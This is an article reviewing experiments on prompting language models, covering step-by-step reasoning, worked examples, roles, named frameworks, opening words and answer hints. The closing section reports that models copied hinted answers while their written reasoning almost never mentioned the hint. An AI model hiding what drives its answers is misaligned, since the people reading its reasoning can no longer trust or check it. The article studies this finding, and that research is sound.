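Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped with filtering and aggregation but not with look-up. This fits the pattern in the pooled benchmarks, because a look-up needs no chain of dependent steps. If the model cannot find the right record, written reasoning helps little. The baseline prompt for filtering and aggregation did not ask for reasoning, so nothing prompted the model to go through the records and note intermediate results.

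The scoring for this comparison may have favoured longer replies. Kate and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the right value appeared anywhere in it. A reply that lists many records on the way to an answer has more chances to include that value.

In a separate test, as the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Models also did better when the relevant record came near the end. The reasoning comparison did not use these controlled lengths, so it doesn't show whether reasoning still helps at 80,000 tokens.

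Asking for an explanation may not help on the largest inputs. The researchers capped every reply at 1,000 tokens, and the largest inputs were 80 times longer than that. A model filtering hundreds of records could not note down each one within the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's theory also predicts little benefit when the number of steps cannot grow with the input.

Running code avoids this limit, because a short program can go through any number of records. Asking for a Python program instead of an answer, and running it, improved overall accuracy for 13 of the 15 models. When the prompt also described the structure of the JSON, switching GPT-4o from answers to code corrected wrong answers on 40% of all aggregation questions and made right answers wrong on 2%. On look-up questions, the switch corrected 1% and made 14% wrong. Ten of the 15 models did better on look-up questions when they answered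 directly.

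## Experiments that alter the content of worked examples

On DSR-Bench, one worked example with steps helped three models on suffix trees but hurt the same three on red-black trees. Scores alone can't show why, because an example can supply a reply format, a method and a sample of the problems to expect at once. Researchers have separated these effects by changing one part of the example and keeping the rest the same.

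If an example helps only through its format, scrambling its reasoning should do little harm, and a scoring program that accepts any format should remove the gain. If it helps through its method, scrambling should do substantial harm, and at least some of the gain should remain under that scoring program.

### Format and method in school mathematics

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions on GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems). The models included Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion, and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so any gain from the examples had to come from something other than the chance to write out steps.

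Eight solved problems from Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper at first seemed to help on GSM8K. Common scoring programs for that benchmark take the last number in a reply as the answer, which can miss a boxed answer, and the examples got the models to finish in a form the programs could read. As the researchers replaced more of the examples' text with "xxx", accuracy fell, and with everything masked it returned to the level without examples. Examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped.

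Cheng and colleagues then corrected the scoring and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training problems. On the stronger models, most of these prompts scored about the same as the prompt without examples, or lower. When they varied the number of examples, the gains they found were around 0.2 points, or two to three problems on GSM8K. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5 72B's score.

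More sophisticated examples, with answers written by Qwen2.5-Max or DeepSeek R1, generally did better than the ordinary ones, but they also rarely beat the prompt without examples.

The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their error counts for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K suggest that the examples affected its answers and helped about as often as they hurt. The model missed 91 problems both with and without eight examples, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. Chance variation between runs can't explain much of the change on those 183 problems, because the model always chose the most probable next token. Accuracy was about 86% either way, and the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points.

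With the corrected scoring, examples clearly raised the accuracy of weaker models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B), so the gain could not have come from answers that were easier to parse. These models presumably lacked methods that newer and larger ones had learned in training. The result is also consistent with the large gains that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022, since they used older models and a baseline of examples without steps.

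### Explanations from different sources, and explanations that don't match

School mathematics is familiar to any recent model. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared explanations on a wider set of tasks. One was Boolean expressions, where the model must find the value of a formula built from True, False, "and", "or" and "not". This is a structured procedural task because the solver works through the formula one operation at a time.

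Each prompt contained six problems that the model had got wrong without examples, now shown with the right answer. The explanations came from people (for two of the tasks), from the model under test, or from one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B:

| Task | Examples, answers only | Request for steps, no examples | Examples, model's own explanations | Examples, GPT-4o-mini explanations | Examples, o3-mini explanations |
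|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Spotting the sarcastic sentence | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Judging causes in a story | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Common-sense questions | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |

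Human explanations scored 77.3% on the common-sense questions and 72.6% on the last task, close to examples with answers only.

On GSM8K, asking for steps without giving examples beat every kind of example, in line with Cheng and colleagues' results. On Boolean expressions, examples with explanations beat that request by 7 to 11 points, though much of the gain probably came from the smaller models. The researchers also chose among the models' own explanations using a "faithfulness" score, which measures how well an explanation fits the model's behaviour. Examples chosen this way beat the best prompt without explanations on Boolean expressions only for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

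The researchers also tested mismatched explanations. In one version, each example's explanation came from another problem in the same task. In the other, it came from a different task. They compared these with matching explanations selected by the faithfulness score, not with examples that had no explanations.

On Boolean expressions, swapping explanations within the task lowered accuracy by 18 points when GPT-4o-mini had written them, 7 points when o3-mini had, and 10 points when the models had written their own. Using explanations from another task lowered it by 9 points. On GSM8K, every kind of mismatch lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The content of the explanations therefore mattered much more on Boolean expressions, where explanations had helped most. Accuracy there with swapped GPT-4o-mini explanations was still about 74%, compared with 67% for answers alone, though those two prompts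 used different example problems. A swapped explanation still shows a formula being worked out piece by piece, which may account for part of the gain.

Llama 3.3 70B solved 55% of GSM8K when its examples were randomly chosen problems with its own explanations, and 90% when the examples were chosen by the faithfulness score. A model that strong does not need to learn school arithmetic from six examples, so the random set probably led it to use a reply format that lost marks or cut its working short.

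### Extra facts in the example's problem

An example can also mislead a model when its reasoning and answer are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only the problem in each example and kept the result a valid instance of the task.

Their logic task, ProverQA, gives a set of facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The researchers added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises. For instance, an example that stated "Alice is a famous musician" might now also state that Bob is one. They did not change the written reasoning, the answers or the test problems. They altered none, two, four, six or all of the eight examples in the prompt, and ran each condition five times.

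| Model | Difficulty | No examples | Eight intact examples | Eight altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | 71.0 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| | Medium | 57.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| | Hard | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Easy | 92.0 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| | Medium | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| | Hard | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Average of 12 models | Easy | 86.0 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| | Medium | 75.1 | 83.3 | 81.2 |
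| | Hard | 61.9 | 69.7 | 67.0 |

On easy problems, the altered examples worked as well as the intact ones. About three quarters of the average gain remained on medium problems, and about two thirds on hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B's drop on medium problems could be chance, because its scores varied by more than 6 points from run to run. Its drop on hard problems is clearer and took it slightly below its score without examples. Newer large models' scores hardly changed. With all eight examples altered, Qwen3.5 27B fell from 87.1% to 86.6% on hard problems. Gemma 4 31B scored 87.3% on those problems without examples and slightly lower with either kind of example.

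The two conditions used the same method and answer format, so the losses must come from the altered problems. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model uses its examples to infer what kind of input to expect. They define an example's usefulness as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so even a correct example can have negative usefulness.

Their test of sentiment classification supports this explanation. They edited 32 example sentences to flip the sentiment (by adding "can't", for instance) and updated the labels to match. With these examples, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 57% on ordinary sentences but rose from 48% to 89% on test sentences with the same kind of edit.

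The position of altered examples may matter as well as their number, because a model may not weigh all its examples equally. When 28 of the 32 sentiment examples contained edits, Llama 2 7B scored 73% with the edited examples in random positions and 58% with them nearest the question. The researchers attributed the lower score to a general tendency of small models to favor recent text. But Llama 3.1 8B did better with the edited examples nearest the question (93%) than in random positions (89%), so the effect seems specific to the model.

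The effect of adding irrelevant numbers to the worked examples for word problems again varied by model. On the harder set, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while accuracy did not fall for the 13B and 70B versions.

### Examples that are smaller or narrower than the test problem

An early and influential case against worked examples came from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the solver rearranges blocks into given stacks, one move at a time. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, wrote prompts that ranged from general to very specific:

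- "Let's think step by step", which suits any problem.
- A worked example that explains why each action is allowed and what state it produces, which suits any planning problem.
- A worked example that takes every stack apart, puts the blocks on the table and builds the goal, which suits any Blocksworld problem.
- Worked examples that build one stack from blocks already on the table.
- The same, but with stacks always in alphabetical order.

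Each prompt was first tested on the problem class it covered. Only the prompts for the narrowest classes gave a meaningful improvement, and accuracy fell quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples.

Next, they gave the prompts the same 261 problems, all of which started with the blocks on the table and asked for a single stack. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test stacks had 3 to 20. The percentages solved were:

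| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Any planning problem, with steps | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Any Blocksworld problem, with steps | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Single stack, without steps | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Single stack, with steps | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues' results support a milder conclusion than their claim that only the most specific prompt kept anything near the full gain. The general Blocksworld prompt beat the specific one by 13 points on Claude 3 Opus, and it trailed on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo by amounts within the margins of error. The two prompts amount to the same method on these problems, because every block starts on the table and the solver can go straight to building. The prompt that explained each action but gave no strategy for building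 stacks helped little or not at all, so the building procedure seems to have been what helped.

The failure on taller stacks is harder to dismiss, but a failure to learn the method is only one possible cause. The researchers considered another, accumulating errors, using bracketed arithmetic, where GPT-4 Turbo also failed as the expressions grew. They ruled it out because five models correctly answered all 118 single-digit calculations that could come up. But that test covered only isolated calculations. In a long expression, the model must also find the right bracket and copy the rest correctly, and errors in those steps can accumulate too.

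They also varied whether the steps were correct. When tracking a coin through a series of flips, GPT-4 Turbo scored 98.9% with correct examples, 96.8% with examples containing wrong steps and 95.7% with only a request for steps. When joining the last letters of several words, it scored 51.1%, 48.2% and 52.5%. Wrong steps barely lowered the scores because the model did as well without any example. But in Zhou and colleagues' algorithmic prompting, planted errors reduced Codex's score to almost zero because Codex relied on the example for its method.

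GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are far behind the best models, so their block-stacking scores don't show the limits of what current models can do. Later experiments on other tasks have weakened the broader claim that a general procedure helps only on problems like the example. In a 2025 experiment, a model used one short rule to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in about a million moves, although each call to the model made only a single move.

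### Detailed examples with and without stated rules

A prompt can supply a method as an example or as a set of rules, and the two can overlap. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, had models prove statements from ontologies, formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. A simplified proof might conclude that every cardiologist is a clinician because every cardiologist treats some heart disease, every heart disease is a disease, and anyone who treats some disease is a clinician.

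The model received the necessary statements mixed with an equal number of irrelevant ones. It had to pick out those it needed, strip them down to the relevant parts and write the proof. Software checked each step. The main test used 350 conclusions from Snomed CT, a large medical vocabulary.

The researchers report that adding one worked example raised the reasoning model Qwen3-32B's rate of correct proofs from 3.8% to 62.0%. However, the 62.0% figure appears to count only replies in the required format, which were 30% of the total. Counting all replies, about 18% contained a correct proof, still roughly a fivefold gain.

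Qwen3-32B produced readable replies more often without the example, but most of those proofs were invalid. The example may have led the model to reason for longer and reach its 5,000-token limit before finishing. The gain in correct proofs with the example can't have come from better formatting, so the example must have supplied some of the method.

Yang and colleagues then compared the standard example, which compressed its proof into two steps, with a detailed version that spelled out nine. The detailed version improved every measure for Qwen3-32B when the prompt did not state the rules of inference, but it slightly lowered accuracy when the prompt stated the five rules. The researchers suggest that the rules already contained what the extra steps would have shown, which left only the disadvantage of a longer prompt.

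When the prompt included the standard example, adding the rules raised the share of Qwen3-32B's replies that were correct proofs from about 18% to 53%. The rules made little difference to o4-mini, which scored about 79% with the example alone and 78% with the rules added. With neither, it scored 74%, so the example added about 5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers think o4-mini had learned the rules in training.

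### Examples of the parts

For a task with several stages, it seems natural to show the model how to do each stage separately. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that this can backfire. They invented symbols for simple operations on words and combined them in pairs. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash means "swap the two words":

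| Kind of example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First part | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Second part | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Whole task | * Rich Humble # | Proud Poor |

One study tested 12 open models on nine combined tasks, giving them a few examples of the whole task and up to 30 of each part. More examples of the whole task raised accuracy, but more examples of the parts usually lowered it. Llama 13B's accuracy, for instance, fell by an average of 7.5 points as the number of examples per part rose from 2 to 30.

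The models often carried out only one of the two operations. As the researchers added examples of the first operation, the models became more likely to do only that one. The models seem to have matched the question to examples mainly by its symbols. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the whole-task examples and the question with a single unrelated symbol, adding examples of the individual operations had almost no effect.

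Showing the intermediate result in the whole-task examples helped only sometimes. With 30 examples of each part and two of the whole task, it raised average accuracy across the 12 models from 64% to 67%, but five models did worse. One common mistake was to perform both operations again in the second step.

The researchers then labelled every example with its place in the sequence and marked the missing stages with question marks. The example of the first part became "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???". Average accuracy rose to 73%, and this version was the best of the three for 10 of the 12 models.

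Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for aligning examples with steps. Suppose a task has T steps and each step uses one of H possible skills. A learner that treats the whole task as a single unit, and sees k examples of it, has a guarantee that with probability 1 − δ

error ≤ (T ln H + ln(1/δ)) / k.

If the learner knows which step each example belongs to, and any two skills give different results on more than a share ε of inputs, it can identify every step correctly with

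(ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε

examples per step. For 10 steps, 100 possible skills, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the first formula needs about 490 examples of the whole task to guarantee an error below 10%. The second needs 20 examples per step. These results prove that a suitable learning rule exists, not that a language model follows it.

The experiments included no frontier models. Llama 3.3 70B reached 92% once the whole-task examples showed the intermediate result, and the extra labels did not raise its score further.

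## Experiments on domain cues: labels, roles and subject hints

A worked example shows a model part of a method. A domain cue shows it no steps, so it usually has to work through what the model already knows. People use the word "cue" for four different changes to a prompt. On the queue problem, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The subject of the items | The queue holds patients' names instead of numbers |
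| An assigned role | "You are an expert programmer." |
| A named method or framework | "Reason with invariants." |
| More specific wording | "List the final queue from front to back, after all three operations." |

### The subject of the items

Counting a list takes the same steps whatever the list contains. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested whether models count some things better than others. They asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols such as emojis. Each list held one kind of item, with no duplicates, and ranged from under ten items to several hundred. Each kind had 80 questions.

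The researchers measured the gap between each model's accuracy on its best and worst kinds of item. They also tried naming the character that separated the items, and putting each item in its own tags. The gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | Plain list | Separator named | Items in tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
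| Kimi K2 | 6 | 13 | 8 |

Even if the subject has no effect, the best and worst of six scores will almost always differ. For a model with a true accuracy of 50% on every kind of item, chance would produce an average gap of about 14 points. The results for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are therefore compatible with no effect, while the gaps for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are too large to be due to chance.

Tokenization could explain some of the gap, because a chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and a city about 3. When every kind of list had roughly the same number of tokens, the gap grew for three models and barely changed for o3. But this control makes the lists differ greatly in how many items the model has to count, since 10,000 tokens hold about 240 chemicals or 3,000 cities. Models also sometimes did badly on symbols, the shortest items, and well on phone numbers, which is better evidence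 against a simple length effect.

It is less clear that the meaning of the items causes the gap. Scrambling the tokens inside each item, which destroys most of the meaning, changed accuracy substantially. But when the researchers also named the separator, accuracy was about the same on scrambled lists as on ordinary ones. The models may be reacting more to the kinds of token in the list than to what the items mean.

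Raising o3's reasoning effort and giving models a Python tool both tended to widen the gap, although the tool raised accuracy overall.

### Planning problems with disguised names

Researchers have also removed familiar words from a problem while keeping its rules. Mystery Blocksworld, introduced in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), is the block-stacking puzzle with its usual words replaced by unrelated ones, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". The prompt still states every rule, so a careful solver could work out the same plan, but GPT-3 solved none of the 600 problems.

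Disguising the problems still lowered scores sharply a year later. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B, the best chat model on the ordinary version, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% and 52.8%, respectively.

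When the prompt explained what each word stood for, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. The model had all the information, but it had to apply the translation at every step.

A more gradual test comes from Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a chat model, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems five times and replaced more of the names with meaningless strings each time:

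| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The 27.5-point fall from first to last has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or illegal moves.

Misleading replacement words seem to be harder for a model to overcome than meaningless ones. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 puzzles, using 15 sets of replacement words. The model solved 96% of the puzzles in their original wording and between 5% and 47% of the reworded ones. It did worst when the new words formed a sensible story, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close".

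QwQ-32B partly made up for the lost names by reasoning for longer. It wrote about 3,600 tokens on an ordinary puzzle and 16,200 on a disguised one. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, its internal representations of each disguised action became more alike across the different disguises. When Kharlapenko and colleagues copied these later representations into the early part of the reasoning, accuracy rose by up to about 10 points. Familiar names apparently gave the model useful representations from the start, which it could otherwise build only by writing out its reasoning.

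Newer models depend less on the names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 planning problems in eight domains, some needing hundreds of moves, and then replaced all the names with random strings. In the latest version of their results, the number solved was:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
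| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. The model often recognised the puzzle behind the random strings, and did so consistently in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld. Recognition doesn't fully explain its score, because in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it did without the disguise. It also reasoned for much longer on the disguised problems.

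These tests removed a helpful label, so they do not show that adding one helps when the problem already has familiar names. In stable matching, the results of changing men and women to workers and tasks were inconclusive.

### Assigned roles

Guides from the major AI companies often recommend giving a model a role, such as a tax analyst or a Python developer. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice in *Playing Pretend* on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered every question 25 times with each prompt, as in the study of step-by-step prompting by Meincke and colleagues, which belongs to the same Wharton series. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from the engineering, law and chemistry parts of MMLU-Pro.

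The researchers compared a baseline with "world-class" experts in eight subjects and with three ignorant roles: a layperson, a young child and a toddler.

On GPQA, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, though with dozens of comparisons it could also be chance. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave Gemini 2.0 Flash modest gains, such as 8.9 points for the engineer role. None of the other five models gained significantly, and nine comparisons showed significant losses.

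Assigning a model an ignorant role often lowered its accuracy, and all three such roles did so for o4-mini on GPQA. Mismatched expert roles could also hurt performance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned expertise outside the question's subject, it refused to answer in about 42% of attempts, typically saying that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

These results make sense because every test used a system prompt that already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the expert roles only replaced general praise with more specific praise. They also added no facts about physics or law, so they could not supply knowledge the model lacked. A model told to act as a toddler, however, can comply by answering badly.

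Roles seem to affect the style of a reply. According to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to at best 68.0%, and longer descriptions lowered it further. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended replies, long expert role descriptions helped in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from a text.

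Neither study used tasks with long procedures. The closest evidence is from college admissions, where giving gpt-oss-120b the role of a matching expert made almost no difference to its score.

### Named methods and frameworks

A prompt can name a way of thinking about a problem without spelling out the steps. Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this on a task from abstract algebra in which the model decides whether every magma that obeys one law also obeys another. A magma is a set with one operation that combines any two elements into one. For example, a single counterexample proves that x ∗ y = y ∗ x does not imply (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z). Proving that one law does imply another requires an argument that covers every magma.

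Four of the prompts gave gpt-oss-120b a mathematical framework. On 50 hard problems, against a baseline of 68%, the results were:

| Framework | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Power-level prior | 70% | +2 |
| Knowledge-base rewriting | 62% | −6 |
| Semantic invariants | 60% | −8 |
| Tree structure | 58% | −10 |

Cázares writes that all four frameworks made the model worse, but one of them scored above the baseline. With 50 problems per prompt, even the largest loss, 10 points, has a margin of error of about 19 points. The baseline is also uncertain, since the model scored only 59.75% without help on the full set of 400 problems. Compared with that score, the changes would range from +10 to −2 points. The experiment gives only weak evidence that the frameworks hurt and no good evidence that they helped.

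The errors suggest that a framework could hurt by encouraging arguments for one answer, which strengthens a bias the model already has. Without help, gpt-oss-120b leaned towards "true", getting 83% of the true implications right but only 38% of the false ones. With a framework, it more often wrote a plausible argument in the framework's terms and then wrongly answered "true". The proof-search instruction given to Llama 3 70B had instead countered that model's bias.

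Cázares got a much larger gain from a prompt that contained a table of small counterexamples and a quick test for one type of true implication. This prompt raised accuracy on the 400 problems from 59.75% to 79.25%. On the competition's official benchmark, however, it scored 55.5%, compared with 56.3% for the baseline. The added rules apparently suited the first set of problems better.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *BaziQA-Benchmark*, tested a framework on traditional Chinese astrology. Their 200 multiple-choice questions come from a fortune-telling competition, and answers count as correct if they match the competition's key. Each question gives a birth chart and asks about a topic such as the person's career or health. The models scored 32% to 37%, compared with 25% for guessing.

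The researchers added a protocol with three stages: assess the chart as a whole, rank the interactions between its symbols by importance, and then map the most important ones to events. The effect on the 2025 questions, in points, was:

| Type of question | DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | +30.0 | −10.0 |
| Personality | +10.0 | −20.0 |
| Annual fortune | +8.0 | +10.0 |
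| Romance | +2.9 | +14.3 |
| Career | −2.5 | +15.0 |
| Family | −3.3 | −10.0 |
| Other | +12.0 | −8.0 |

The 2025 competition had only 40 questions, or about six per type, so one or two questions could produce most of these swings. Across models and years, the protocol likewise helped in some cases and hurt in others. It included instructions to rank interactions and apply the rules of astrology but not the rules themselves, so following its three stages would not give a model any rules it didn't already know.

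### More specific wording

Experiments on specific wording have found much larger gains. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 write 30 detailed reasoning problems, six in each of five categories, and then write moderate and vague versions of each. The detailed versions averaged 124 tokens and the vague ones 57. GPT-4 and o3-mini then attempted every version.

With no other prompting technique, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vague versions to 83% on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised all of these scores but left most of the difference, with GPT-4 going from 72% to 90% and o3-mini from 45% to 78%. The gains also varied by category:

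| Category | Vague | Detailed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45% | 92% | 47 |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 86% | 36 |
| Code | 48% | 77% | 29 |
| Common sense | 71% | 79% | 8 |
| Decisions | 52% | 54% | 2 |

Kim concludes that procedural tasks benefit most from explicit guidance and that smaller models depend on it more. Another explanation is that the vague versions left out part of the problem. The instruction for making them was to "remove guidance and constraints", and a mathematics or logic problem often has no definite answer once a constraint is removed. A common-sense question would lose less. Nobody checked the rewritten problems by hand, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers.

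The experiment therefore probably measured the effect of missing information more than the effect of a cue. It is still useful to prompt writers, since incomplete problem statements are a common mistake. But it does not show that extra wording helps when the baseline already states the whole problem, as the queue prompt does.

### Cues at the start of the reply

A few words can have a large effect even when they carry almost no information. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or trained with rewards to reason. They wrote the first one or two tokens of the reply and let the model continue, much as Kojima and colleagues had done with "Let's think step by step".

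To find a good opening for a model's answers, the researchers listed 20 that the model was already likely to produce. They sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening and chose the opening whose answers agreed most often, so they did not need to know the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

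Longer replies do not fully explain the gain. With some other openings, Olmo wrote twice as much but still scored below the baseline. The word's position also mattered. In a separate test with a baseline of 38%, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised the score to about 70%, while inserting it later lowered the score to between 23% and 30%.

The effect seems to come from the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning texts in one stage of Olmo's training, so the word had become a signal for such text. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retraining the model. When replies started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on the mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

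They similarly replaced "step by step", the usual request for reasoning, with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as the retrained model's 15% with "Think step by step". These scores are low because the models had less training than the released version, but the results show that a phrase can prompt reasoning without describing it.

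The right opening word may not be enough to make every model reason. Neither main model had been trained with reinforcement learning, but Olmo at least had seen many examples of written reasoning. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B. Models already trained with reinforcement learning may also gain little, because that training makes these openings more common. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 14% to 65% and of Qwen's from 4% to 58%.

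### When a cue supplies something the model lacks

A cue adds information when the rest of the prompt leaves the task ambiguous. Suppose a prompt says to add 49 to an empty list, add 85, and then remove one item. A queue removes the oldest item, leaving [85], while a stack removes the newest, leaving [49], so the word "queue" determines the answer. If the prompt already says that items leave from the front, the word adds no information, but it could still help a model that had not recognised the queue, as familiar names helped on the planning problems.

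A hint that contains the answer raises accuracy for a different reason, because the model can use it without solving the problem. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) appended such hints to 100 problems from each of four datasets, attributing the answer to a professor or labelling it as restricted data. On the logic dataset, correct hints raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average accuracy from 41% to 82% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 62%.

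The models often copied the hinted answer, as their results with wrong hints show. On a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, wrong hints lowered Gemini's accuracy from 68% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 68% to 58%. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 18% to 48% when the professor's answer was a plain number, but only to 26% when it was a sum the model had to work out.

The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the hints. When the hint labelled as restricted data gave the correct number, GPT-4o solved 71% of the competition problems but mentioned the hint in only 3% of its replies. An experimenter who reads the working may therefore mistake a leaked answer for a helpful cue, so testing the same wording with a wrong answer is a better check.
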